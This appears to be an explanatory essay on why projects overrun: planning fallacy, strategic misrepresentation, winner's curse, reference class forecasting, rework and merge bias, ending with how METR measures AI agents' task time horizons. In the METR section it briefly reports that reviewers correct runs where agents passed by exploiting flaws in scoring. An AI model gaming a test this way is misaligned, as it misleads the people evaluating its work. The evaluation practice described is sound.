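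But listing a task's steps can also mislead planners. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry in a word processor. Estimates were lower when the question mentioned adding italics and bold, which are quick, than when it mentioned no particular step. In another experiment, students imagined getting ready for a date. Those whose question mentioned the first step, taking off their jogging clothes, gave longer estimates than those whose question mentioned the last, putting on the clothes they had chosen. Mentioning steps that people would have thought of anyway had no effect. Nagase adds that at least two other research groups found no benefit from breaking tasks down.

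Plans for large projects usually list many parts, but a detailed plan can still be too optimistic. If it lists many small jobs that everyone understands and leaves out the long and awkward ones, the detail could even make the estimate worse.

### Understating the cost on purpose

Even in the laboratory, predictions depend on what people stand to gain. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* cites experiments in which paying people for accurate predictions reduced the bias and paying them to finish quickly made it worse. Nagase describes a study of 85 students in which those who told their prediction to an experimenter they knew showed the usual optimism, while those who predicted anonymously did not. This seems to conflict with Buehler's finding that a warning about accuracy had no effect, but wanting to please someone in the room is probably a stronger motive than wanting to do well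 in a later comparison.

The stakes on large projects are much higher. Flyvbjerg describes cities competing for national money to build railways. A city that submits an honest forecast is likely to lose the grant to one that doesn't, so no city can risk being the first to reform. He calls the resulting understatement "strategic misrepresentation" and says plainly that it is lying.

Some of the evidence for deliberate understatement comes from people who did it. The American planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed officials, consultants and planners about public transport projects. Planners, engineers and economists told him that they had revised their forecasts repeatedly until the numbers satisfied their superiors. Flyvbjerg cites Wachs's work and similar interviews with British project managers. These interviews are good evidence that deliberate understatement happens, but they don't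 show what share of the average overrun it causes, because people who agree to talk about manipulating forecasts are not a random sample.

The rest of the case is circumstantial. Flyvbjerg argues that honest technical errors would fall on both sides of the truth and shrink as methods improved, whereas the errors in transport forecasts mostly go one way and did not shrink in seventy years. In the data he used, rail lines went over budget and carried 51% fewer passengers than forecast. Underestimating costs and overestimating passenger numbers both make a railway easier to approve. Roads also went over budget, but they carried about 10% more traffic than forecast, so their traffic forecasts, if anything, understated the case for building them.

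Optimism could also produce most of this. An enthusiast for a railway will expect it to cost little and attract many passengers. Kahneman and Tversky warned that errors of judgement stay compelling even to people who know about them, so seventy years without improvement doesn't prove that forecasters were lying. An overrun alone cannot show what a forecaster believed. Jean Drapeau, the mayor of Montreal, put the cost of the 1976 Olympics at $120 million and declared that they "can no more have a deficit than a man can have a baby". Buehler and colleagues note that the stadium's retractable roof alone eventually cost that much and was not in place until 1989. Drapeau may have been lying, or he may have believed what he said. A private estimate made at the same time, but higher than the public one, would settle such a case.

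Flyvbjerg accepts both explanations. He thinks optimism matters most where political pressure is low, and misrepresentation where it is high. This is plausible but hard to test unless somebody measures the pressure independently of the overruns.

A low estimate only has to be believed until the project is under way. Cantarelli, in *Kahneman's legacy in project management*, reviews research on escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. Stopping makes a loss certain, while continuing offers some chance of recovery, and people facing losses tend to gamble. Money already spent, concern for reputation and political pressure also discourage stopping. A promoter who understands this has little reason to worry about the true cost emerging later.

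### Choosing the lowest estimate

Estimates can be too low even if every estimator is honest and unbiased. Suppose a bridge will cost £100 million whoever builds it. Three contractors estimate the cost independently, and each is equally likely to arrive at £80 million, £100 million or £120 million, so each is right on average. Each bids its estimate without adding any profit, and the client accepts the lowest bid.

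There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely combinations of bids. In 19 of them at least one contractor bids £80 million, in 7 the lowest bid is £100 million, and in one all three contractors bid £120 million. The average winning bid is therefore

(19 × 80 + 7 × 100 + 1 × 120) ÷ 27 ≈ £86.7 million.

Suppose a project will cost £100 million, and three contractors independently bid their own estimates, each equally likely to be £80 million, £100 million or £120 million. If the client accepts the lowest bid, it will be an underestimate 70% of the time, and the average overrun will be 17%. The losing bids will average about £106.7 million. Adding bidders makes an underestimate more likely, and with ten, the winning bid is £80 million 98% of the time. More accurate estimates reduce the overrun. If the three contractors' possible estimates were £90 million, £100 million and £110 million, the average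 overrun would fall to about 7%.

The lowest bid tends to underestimate the cost. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it is closely related to regression towards the mean, which Kahneman and Tversky wrote about. Firms that did exceptionally well last year will on average do somewhat worse this year, because some of them were merely lucky. Similarly, an exceptionally low bid partly reflects an efficient contractor and partly a mistake, so the client should expect some of the saving to disappear.

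The contract determines who pays for the mistake. If the price is truly fixed, the contractor takes the loss and the client records no overrun. If the contractor can claim for extras, the client pays.

Low bids cannot explain most of the Oxford figures, because those are measured from the decision to build, which usually comes before the main contracts. But governments also choose among projects. A ministry that ranks twenty schemes by their promised benefits per pound and funds the best five will tend to pick schemes whose costs were underestimated and whose benefits were overestimated. Flyvbjerg infers bias from the fact that errors do not average out to zero. Selection weakens that inference, because even unbiased errors would not average out to zero among projects approved partly because of them. His point about the lack of improvement holds up better, because better data and methods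 should reduce the errors in honest estimates, and selection should then produce smaller average errors among approved projects.

Rejected projects would make the best test, but we can't know what they would have cost because they were never built. The closest alternative is to compare different groups of projects. In *Planning for the planning fallacy*, Grushka-Cockayne, Read and De Reyck (2012) analysed 4,000 public and private projects in the United States and Britain from two sources. Practically every project in one dataset went over budget, while the other dataset showed little or no planning fallacy in cost or duration. They also found that how a client selects contractors and buys the work affects project performance. Human psychology was presumably much the same in both datasets, so the difference must come from the organisations or their projects. The preliminary analysis does not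 establish whether the cause was incentives, project selection, or easier work.

### Reference class forecasting, step by step

If planners go wrong because they ignore the results of past projects, making them use those results should fix the problem. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a five-step method for doing this and illustrated it with a publisher predicting a book's sales.

1. Choose a class of similar cases, such as other books on the same topic.
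2. Find the average and the spread for the class. Suppose the average is 4,000 copies.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand. The publisher likes this book and guesses 12,000.
4. Judge how well such guesses predict outcomes. The publisher thinks that, given two manuscripts, they could pick the better seller 80% of the time. A coin would manage 50%, so Kahneman and Tversky rescale this to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, where 0 means no predictive skill and 1 means perfect skill.
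5. Move the guess towards the average accordingly: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

A publisher with no skill at predicting sales should predict 4,000 for every book. Skill should also determine the range around the estimate. If predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with outcomes, the range for a single book should be √(1 − 0.4²), or about 92%, as wide as the range for the whole class. Many of Kahneman and Tversky's students found it hard to believe that knowing the details of a case narrows the range by only about 8%.

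The version that Flyvbjerg developed for the British government is simpler. The planner chooses a class of finished projects, works out the distribution of their cost overruns, and uses it to adjust the new project's estimate by a percentage called an uplift. In 2003 the Treasury told civil servants to correct for optimism in this way, and from August 2004 local authorities that wanted money for transport projects had to apply uplifts. The size of the uplift depended on how much risk of an overrun the funder would accept.

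| Type of project | Finished projects in the class | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk of overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

The first recorded use was on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, Tram Line 2, in October 2004. Its promoter put the basic cost at £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, for contingencies and optimism, making about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed this for the Scottish Parliament. It found the estimate carefully prepared, and then applied the rail uplifts to the basic cost:

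£255 million × 1.40 = £357 million, with a 50% chance of staying within budget;

£255 million × 1.57 ≈ £400 million, with an 80% chance.

The promoter's allowance of 25% was well below the 40% needed, based on earlier rail projects, for an even chance of staying within budget. Its budget of £320 million was therefore more likely than not to prove too small. Arup thought that even £400 million might be too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at final approval and this one was at a much earlier stage.

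The £400 million forecast for Line 2 was never properly tested, because Edinburgh did not build the line as planned. In 2014 the city opened a single shortened line that combined parts of two proposed routes and cost about £776 million. That was a notorious overrun on a later budget, but it is little evidence of whether £400 million was right for the original scheme.

### The track record

Even if the uplifts used in reference class forecasting make forecasts accurate, this doesn't show that planners were optimistic, as the theory behind the method holds. An uplift taken from past overruns will correct the average whether the overruns came from optimism, lying or the choice of low estimates, provided that the same causes keep operating to the same degree. Flyvbjerg presents this as an advantage, since the method works without anyone having to settle the argument about causes.

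Planners' reactions to reference class forecasting are better evidence about the causes. Planners who underestimate costs by mistake should welcome a better forecast, while those who do it deliberately should avoid one. Flyvbjerg reports that none of the several hundred transport forecasts he had reviewed used a reference class. Few planners had heard of the idea, though, so this might reflect ignorance rather than avoidance.

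There is less evidence that the method is accurate than its reputation suggests. The experiments by Roy and colleagues are encouraging, but they involved small tasks. For transport, we can compare the 2004 uplifts with the much larger set of projects that Flyvbjerg's group had collected by 2023. In the original class of roads, only 40% of projects stayed within 10% of their budget. In the later data, 42% of roads finished on or under budget, so an uplift of 15% would probably have been too much for the typical road. The 40% rail uplift that was supposed to give even odds also looks too high, because the average overrun in the later data was 34%. The higher rail uplift fits the later data better. A quarter of the later rail projects overran by more than 50%, which is roughly in line with a 20% chance of exceeding a 57% uplift.

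This is only a rough check, because the same group collected both sets of data and the later set probably includes many of the earlier projects. Even so, it suggests that the uplifts were a reasonable guide to the risk of a large overrun but too high for ordinary projects.

The English road schemes in Chapman's study typically came in under budget in the later years. Uplifts may also have helped there, but so may the other reforms of the period. Persistent underruns can also mean that budgets are too large. Cantarelli cites work by Love and colleagues on pessimism bias, in which inflated allowances for risk cause this problem.

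Even with better data, an uplift would correct only the error that projects in a class have in common, much as Buehler's students became less biased without becoming more accurate. Multiplying every road estimate by 1.15 leaves the roads in the same order of cost, so it can't help a minister decide which to build. This is a bigger problem when projects in the same class turn out very differently. For IT projects, the British guidance could offer only a range from 10% to 200%, with no probabilities.

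### Gaming the uplift and spending the reserve

Contractors can easily defeat an uplift they know about. Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues point out that a contractor who expects a 25% uplift can underestimate by 20%. The contractor estimates £80 million for a job that will cost £100 million, and the uplift brings the figure back to £100 million. If the client compares estimates before the uplift, the contractor gains an advantage over honest rivals. Once enough contractors do this, past overruns no longer match the errors in new estimates, and the uplift has to rise.

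Flyvbjerg accepts that reference class forecasting alone will not work on people who don't want accurate forecasts. He proposes that independent bodies review the figures, that promoters carry the risk of their own forecasts, and that those who consistently mislead face professional or even criminal penalties.

A generous budget creates a different problem, because contractors and managers tend to spend a reserve they know exists. Suppose a government approves 100 roads estimated at £100 million each and adds the 32% uplift to every one, setting aside £13.2 billion. If the roads overran by 20%, the average in Flyvbjerg's early data, they would cost £12 billion, and the government would have budgeted £1.2 billion more than it needed. Flyvbjerg therefore recommends the lower uplift for funders with many projects, who can use savings on one to pay for overruns on another, and the higher uplift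 for a client with a single project and no other money. He also wants tight contracts, so that builders do not treat the reserve as theirs. Even so, a budget that a project will probably not exceed puts little pressure on its managers to control costs.

### Choosing the class, and projects that really are new

A forecaster has to decide which past projects count as similar, and the forecast can depend heavily on that choice. A broad class provides plenty of data, but its projects may have little in common with the one being planned. A narrower class is more relevant but may contain only a few cases, none of them extreme. The publisher in Kahneman and Tversky's example could compare a new book with all hardback novels, with books on the same topic, or with the same author's previous books, and would get a different average from each group.

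The choice of reference class can change the budget considerably, as the British categories show. They group guided buses that run on wheels with roads, and guided buses that run on tracks with rail. If planners accept a 20% risk of overrun, a scheme with a basic cost of £100 million gets a budget of £132 million as a road project and £157 million as a rail project. The rail category also had only 46 projects, which ranged from trams to high-speed lines. A promoter who wants a low figure can argue about the class instead of the cost, so the method still relies on judgement, but it makes that judgement visible.

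The easiest way for planners to avoid an unwelcome reference class is to claim that their project is unique. *The Uniqueness Trap* (2025), a *Harvard Business Review* article by Flyvbjerg and three colleagues, discusses this habit. In Cantarelli's summary, managers believe that their projects are unique when they rarely are, and so dismiss lessons from other projects, underestimate the risks and overestimate the opportunities. Kahneman and Tversky had predicted much the same.

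It is hard to tell whether managers who call their projects unique are biased or correct. Unusual projects are probably riskier, so we would expect these managers to have larger overruns even if they were good judges of uniqueness. To show bias, a researcher would need an independent measure of how unusual each project was. But a manager who believes that a project is unprecedented should allow more for surprises, and it is a mistake to use that belief as a reason to ignore other people's overruns, even if the belief is correct.

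Flyvbjerg argues that most projects are new only to the people building them. A city may be building its first tram, but hundreds of other cities have already built one. He thinks the outside view helps most in these cases, because local planners have no experience to correct their estimates. He concedes that when the technology itself is new, comparable past projects are harder to find, and that a historical record won't predict an outcome worse than any it contains.

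Kahneman and Tversky suggested a partial solution for projects without close precedents. It may be impossible to compare two new technologies by cost, but planners can still compare how far each went over budget, because people in different fields make unrealistic plans for much the same reasons. A company building the first machine of its kind could therefore look at the overruns on other first-of-their-kind machines. The range would be wide, perhaps too wide to help much in setting a budget, but it would show whether the company's existing estimate was at the optimistic end.

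## How does complexity itself make work take longer?

Planners can estimate every task in a project without bias and still underestimate the whole project. Some tasks can't start until others finish, a mistake in one can spoil others, and a hard winter can delay them all. These effects make a project longer, but they cause an overrun only if the plan leaves them out. Plans often leave them out because planners usually estimate each task separately and add up the times along the longest chain of dependent tasks.

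### Skewed durations

Suppose a project consists of ten tasks in sequence, and each has an even chance of finishing within a week. The project will probably take more than ten weeks, because task durations are skewed toward long times, like the drives to work in Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's example.

Researchers often describe such durations with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. Its average is

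average = median × e^(σ²/2),

where σ measures the spread. With a median of one week and a σ of 0.8, about two-thirds of tasks take between 0.45 and 2.2 weeks, and the average is e^0.32, or 1.38 weeks. The ten tasks together take 13.8 weeks on average, and have only about one chance in six of finishing within ten. A planner who adds up the most likely durations, as in Jørgensen's software example, does even worse. The most likely duration of each task is 0.53 weeks, which makes a plan of 5.3 weeks.

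The mistake is in adding up the tasks' medians, which don't sum to the project's median when durations are skewed. The project's average is the sum of its tasks' averages, so a planner who had estimated the average for each task would have arrived at 13.8 weeks.

Real tasks seem to be this skewed. Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, report that the lognormal was a plausible fit in every set of project records they tested. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) ranged from about 0.37 to above 2, with a median of about 1. The example's σ of 0.8 corresponds to a coefficient of 0.95, which is typical. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) also finds that the lognormal describes construction delays better than the triangular and beta curves of traditional schedule models.

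Some of the records needed a correction first, because they showed suspiciously many tasks finishing exactly on time. Trietsch and Baker think that people who finish early often report finishing on the planned date. If the next task also waits for that date, the project loses the time saved on quick tasks but is still delayed by slow ones. In the example, if every task takes at least the full week, the average total rises from 13.8 weeks to 15.9.

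### Parallel work

A factory can't open until four contractors have all finished. Each has an 80% chance of finishing on time, which sounds safe enough. If their delays are independent, the chance that all four are on time is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%.

The average delay grows too. Say each contractor takes 10 weeks if all goes well and 15 otherwise. Each takes 11 weeks on average, but the factory has to wait for the slowest, who takes 13 weeks on average.

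Schedulers call this merge bias. PERT, a scheduling method that the US Navy introduced in the 1950s, has this bias because it calculates the chance of finishing on time from only the chain of tasks with the longest expected duration, even though any of the other chains could turn out to be the slowest. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* discusses a real case in which a manager relying on PERT would have thought the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor.

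A more recent case comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal spending. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* describes the early 2011 schedule for a Coast Guard cutter. The cutter's preliminary delivery depended directly on 57 other tasks. Even if each task had a 99% chance of being on time, the chance of all 57 being on time would be only 56%. The schedule had 3,920 activities left, and a recent programme review had identified one risk.

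The 41% figure applies when the contractors' delays are independent and the schedule has no spare time before the opening. If the same storm tends to delay all four, they are also more often all on time, so the chance is between 41% and 80%. Spare time raises it further. The arithmetic is certain, but most of the evidence on how much delay this effect causes comes from simulations and individual schedules like these.

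### Rework

People also have to do some of the work again. Suppose 30% of all work turns out to be wrong, including 30% of the corrections. The project then needs its planned work, plus 30% for corrections, plus 9% for corrections to the corrections, and so on:

1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43.

A plan that allows for a single round of corrections still overruns by 10%. If half of all work is wrong, the total work is twice the amount planned.

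The formula assumes that a correction takes as much effort as the original task, and it leaves out how long an error goes unnoticed. In *The rework cycle*, Cooper (1993), a management consultant, considered that delay the most important cause of cost and schedule crises. He pictured a project as work flowing between four pools. Each piece starts in the pool of work to be done. When people complete it, it moves to work really done if it is right, or to undiscovered rework if it is wrong. Faulty work stays there until a test or a later task exposes the error, which may take months or years. Then it moves to known rework, and people do it again, perhaps wrongly.

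Progress reports count work as finished even if it contains undiscovered errors and will have to be redone. Cooper describes a "90 percent syndrome", in which a company reports that a project is 90% complete when the true figure may be 70%. The project then seems to stay at 90% for a very long time.

Meanwhile, other people build on the errors. In *Project Dynamics*, a lecture at MIT, Lyneis (2012) simulates a project with 1,000 tasks. Each takes one person a month, and the staff normally get 85% of their work right. The formula above gives 1,000 ÷ 0.85 = 1,176 person-months, so the budget of 1,200 looks sufficient. But in the simulation, undiscovered errors cause errors in later work, and the project uses 1,570 person-months, 31% over budget.

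Cooper reports from dozens of development projects that rework often takes up most of the effort, making the total more than double the original work. His model originated in a legal dispute in which Ingalls Shipbuilding claimed $500 million from the US Navy for disruption to two shipbuilding programmes, blaming the Navy's delays and design changes. The Navy agreed to pay $447 million in 1978, and according to *Naval Ship Production*, the model was the basis for at least $200–300 million of that. The Navy evidently found the model hard to dismiss, but the settlement doesn't show that the model was accurate, and Ingalls had every reason to favour a model that traced its costs back to the Navy.

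Engineers widely believe that the later an error is found, the more expensive it is to fix, by a large margin. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) estimated the increase for NASA. If an error in the requirements costs 1 unit to fix straight away, it costs 3–8 units during design, 7–16 during manufacturing, 21–78 during integration and testing, and from 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is in use.

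Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found nothing like this in 171 software projects. Developers took a median of 13 minutes to resolve a requirements error caught in a requirements review, 33 minutes for one caught in integration testing (the slowest stage), and 24 minutes for one caught in system testing. Menzies and colleagues also traced nearly every citation of the rule to one 1981 book and its related works, whose original data nobody can now check.

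The two studies may both be right, because they covered different kinds of work. The NASA estimates were for systems like large spacecraft and military aircraft, and the highest were for errors in systems already in use. Half of the software projects lasted 61 days or less, and their records stop at acceptance testing. Two of the four researchers also worked for the organization that promoted the development method used on all 171 projects, and the teams removed 44% of their errors before coding began. The cost of fixing a late error probably depends more on how much people have built on it than on its age.

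### Coordination and Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, is known for the warning that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Newcomers need training from people who are already behind with their own work, and everybody then has more colleagues to keep informed. Among n people there are

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

possible pairs. Five people have 10 links between them, ten have 45, and fifty have 1,225.

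Time spent coordinating can make a larger team slower than a smaller one. If each person spent 2% of the week coordinating with each colleague, a team of n people would do the work of n × (1 − 0.02 × (n − 1)) people working alone. That comes to 8.2 for a team of ten and 13 for a team of 25, but only 8.8 for a team of 40.

The calculation assumes that everyone has to deal with everyone else, which managers try to prevent. If the fifty people work in ten teams of five, and one person from each team deals with the other teams, there are 10 links within each team and 45 between teams, for a total of 145 instead of 1,225. This works only if the project can be divided into parts that require little discussion between teams.

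Open-source software provides most of the large-scale evidence. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, studied 201 projects with teams of between 2 and 1,711 people. After allowing for differences in how the teams collaborated, they found that doubling team size was associated with 22–30% lower productivity per member. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, repeated the analysis with four different data-extraction tools and reached the same conclusion with each, though the figures varied.

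These results show diminishing returns, but larger teams still got more done. Twice as many people, each producing 70–78% as much, produce 40–56% more in total. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) reports a steeper decline, equivalent to about 40% fewer code submissions per developer for each doubling of team size, but the total still rises by 19%. Coordination may not explain all of the decline, because popular open-source projects attract many people who contribute one small fix, which lowers the average without slowing anyone down.

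Other studies have found that productivity per person rises with team size. Gote and colleagues attribute much of this to the choice of projects and measures, but the effect may be real in small teams. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) discusses a study of projects with fewer than 20 contributors, where the benefit of a larger team began to fade above ten members. Productivity was higher when a few developers did most of the work and the rest contributed occasionally, an arrangement similar to the "surgical teams" that Brooks described.

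None of this tests Brooks's law, which is about adding people to a project that is already late. A good test would compare late projects that hired more people with similar ones that didn't. Lyneis's simulations include the effect, because their newcomers work more slowly and make more mistakes. But he explains that modellers first set the size of such effects by common sense and check it against data later. Brooks's law is plausible for a project near its deadline, when newcomers have little time to make up for the time spent training them, but the statistics from open-source projects don't establish it.

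### Shared causes and knock-on delays

If the thousands of tasks in a large project were independent, good and bad luck would cancel out, and the largest projects would be the most predictable. For n equal tasks in sequence, each with a coefficient of variation of 0.95, the relative spread of the total would be 0.95 ÷ √n, which is 30% for ten tasks, 9.5% for a hundred and about 1% for ten thousand.

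They aren't, because tasks on the same project have causes of delay in common, such as weak management, a shortage of skilled labour or a new regulation. Trietsch and Baker represent these with a single factor, B:

duration of a task = B × the task's own independent duration.

B differs between projects but is the same for every task within a project. If B's coefficient of variation is 0.3, the relative spread of the total is 32% for a hundred tasks and 30% for ten thousand, and adding more tasks never brings it below 30%.

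Trietsch and Baker checked the independence assumption against two small groups of completed projects. In one group of nine, eight would have missed a deadline that PERT rated 90% safe, mostly because the estimates were optimistic. The other group, of five, is better evidence for shared causes because bias mattered less there. If the tasks had been independent, the chance of a total as low as the actual one would have been below 1% for two of the projects and above 99% for a third. Independent tasks would hardly ever produce three such extreme results out of five, but five projects is a very small sample.

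Delays also spread from task to task. Schedules usually have some spare time between tasks, which planners call float, and a delay passes to the next task only if it uses up the float. Suppose each task has two others waiting for it. If a delay has a 40% chance of passing to each of them, one late task makes 0.8 others late on average, and the delay soon dies out. At 60%, one late task makes 1.2 others late, and the delay can spread through the whole schedule. The threshold is

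chance of passing on a delay = 1 ÷ average number of tasks waiting for each task.

Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues looked for this threshold in 323 schedules from 77 construction projects (*Activity networks determine project performance*, 2022). In schedules below it, fewer than 1% of tasks had delays larger than the project could absorb. Above it, the share rose to as much as 15%, though not in every project. The size of the critical path, the chain of tasks with no spare time that managers traditionally watch, did not help to explain the delays. The critical path also becomes a smaller part of the schedule as projects grow. With ten times as many tasks, its share falls to about a sixth of what it was.

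This evidence that dependencies matter is useful but weaker than it looks, because Vazquez and colleagues calculated both the chance of passing on a delay and the share of badly delayed tasks from the same recorded delays. The two were therefore almost bound to rise together. *Uncovering the fragility of large-scale engineering project networks* (Santolini, Ellinas and Nicolaides, 2020) studied 14 engineering projects and found that a disruption to one task could affect tasks up to four steps later. The biggest disruptions hit tasks on which many others depended in the projects that performed badly, and tasks with few dependents in those that performed well.

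Knock-on delays can also help produce fat tails like those of IT projects. *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) analyses networks in which very long delays are fairly common, as they are under the lognormal distribution. When such delays add up, an extremely large total, such as three years, usually comes from one enormous delay rather than many moderate ones. A few days of float after each task will not absorb a delay that large. This may be how some IT overruns became so large, but the data on IT projects can't confirm it because they record total costs, not the delays inside each project.

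### When repair fails

Skewed durations, waiting, rework, meetings and knock-on delays all make a project more expensive, but they don't stop it from finishing. Suppose a building has 1,000 components, and the crew has a 2% chance of installing each one wrongly. The chance that the crew installs every component correctly the first time is about two in a billion. The building still gets finished, because inspectors find the twenty or so mistakes and the crew replaces those components. If the inspectors catch the mistakes promptly, this adds about 2% to the work.

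The chance of doing a long job without error therefore says very little about the chance of completing it, provided that someone can find the errors and put them right. The same will be true of AI agents, to the extent that they can do this. A project fails outright when it can no longer detect and repair its errors, or when something else ends it first:

- Someone makes a mistake that nobody can undo. A crew can replace a beam, but engineers can't recall a rocket after launch.
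- Nobody notices an error until it has done its damage. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one piece of software produced thruster data in imperial units and another expected metric units. The mistake would have been trivial to fix on the ground.
- Time, money or political support runs out while the errors are still fixable. The US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a partly built particle accelerator in Texas, in 1993.
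- The finished product is no longer wanted or allowed. The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island cost about $5 billion against an original estimate of $217 million. It never operated commercially, because of opposition over how people would evacuate in an accident.
- Repairs create new work as fast as they complete it.

Ford and Taylor (2006), in *Managing Tipping Point Dynamics in Single Development Projects*, worked out when repairs start to create too much work. In their example, inspectors discover that the steel in a concrete column is too thin. Replacing the column may mean demolishing sound beams above and below it, and the crew also has to build temporary supports that were never in the plan. Let f be the fraction of work that inspectors reject, and s the number of new tasks that each rejected task creates. Every task that reaches inspection then leads to f corrections and f × s new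 tasks on average, so the total work is

1 ÷ (1 − f × (1 + s))

times the plan. With f at 30% and no new tasks, this is the familiar 1.43. If each rejected task creates one new one, the total is 2.5 times the plan, and if it creates two, ten times. At about 2.3 new tasks, f × (1 + s) reaches 1 and the project never finishes. Near this point, a slightly higher error rate can turn a merely expensive project into a hopeless one.

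Pressure to meet a deadline can keep a project from finishing. In Ford and Taylor's model, people who fall behind rush and make more mistakes, which puts them further behind. The project that needs 2.5 times its planned work has 30% of its work rejected. If rushing raises that share to 50%, f × (1 + s) is exactly 1, and the backlog stops shrinking. In their simulations, moving the deadline in response to progress could prevent this.

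Ford and Taylor cite American nuclear power plants as evidence for the model. Of 1,370 progress reports from 52 plants under construction between 1977 and 1982, 37% showed no net progress and 5% showed the plant further from completion than before. Projects near a tipping point would be expected to show this pattern, but changing safety regulations were also adding work at the time, which could have produced it on its own. Ford and Taylor also lacked the data to fit their model to a particular project. They chose reasonable values for a hypothetical one and showed that it behaved like the construction of the second reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee.

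That reactor was due to be running by mid-1977, but it was only 49% complete then. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, cancelled it in 1995, when it was 61% complete and had cost $1.7 billion. The authority resumed construction in 2007, and the reactor entered service in 2016, 39 years late.

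## How long a task can AI systems complete, and how is that measured?

Researchers test AI agents on much smaller jobs than building a reactor, mostly software tasks that would take one person between a few seconds and several days. The best-known results come from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and introduced the time horizon.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), adds some details. The method has four steps.

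1. METR assembles a set of tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A short one might be to write a single function, and a long one to debug a complex system.
2. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, with much the same instructions and tools as the agents get. About four people typically attempt each task. The task's "human time" is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the human time is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. An ordinary average would be 2.5 hours, so the geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person.
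3. An agent attempts each task six times, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text it can process. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got a pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct those scores.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

The curve is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*),

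where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

### Reading one curve

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two numbers determine the whole curve relating success rate to task length. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (137 ÷ 25)^*k* = 4, which makes *k* about 0.82.

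The curve predicts that GPT-5 will complete 66% of tasks that take a person one hour and 26% of those that take eight hours. For a 99% success rate, it gives a task length of about 29 seconds. That figure is an extrapolation, and METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, the horizon depends heavily on the required success rate, so someone who needs near-certain success can't rely on the headline figure.

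The 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and the rate on most individual tasks is far from 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs on a task, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, whereas METR's curves would imply about 60% if the runs were independent. Rerunning an agent after it fails is therefore less useful than a 50% success rate suggests.

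A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, though people often confuse the two. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repeating a task also doesn't make it a longer task. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

### Horizons and doubling times since 2019

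METR published its first results in March 2025, using 170 tasks. It found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR replaced the original suite with the current one of 228 tasks, which raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

The new tasks changed the results for existing models, even though the models themselves had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because the horizons of recent models rose and those of older models fell, progress looked faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

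METR changed its harness at the same time, but this mattered less. On the old tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in the old harness and 78 in the new one, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. These differences are well within the margins of error, which are very wide.

The table shows some horizons on the January suite. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, so the earlier figures may have changed slightly.

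| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

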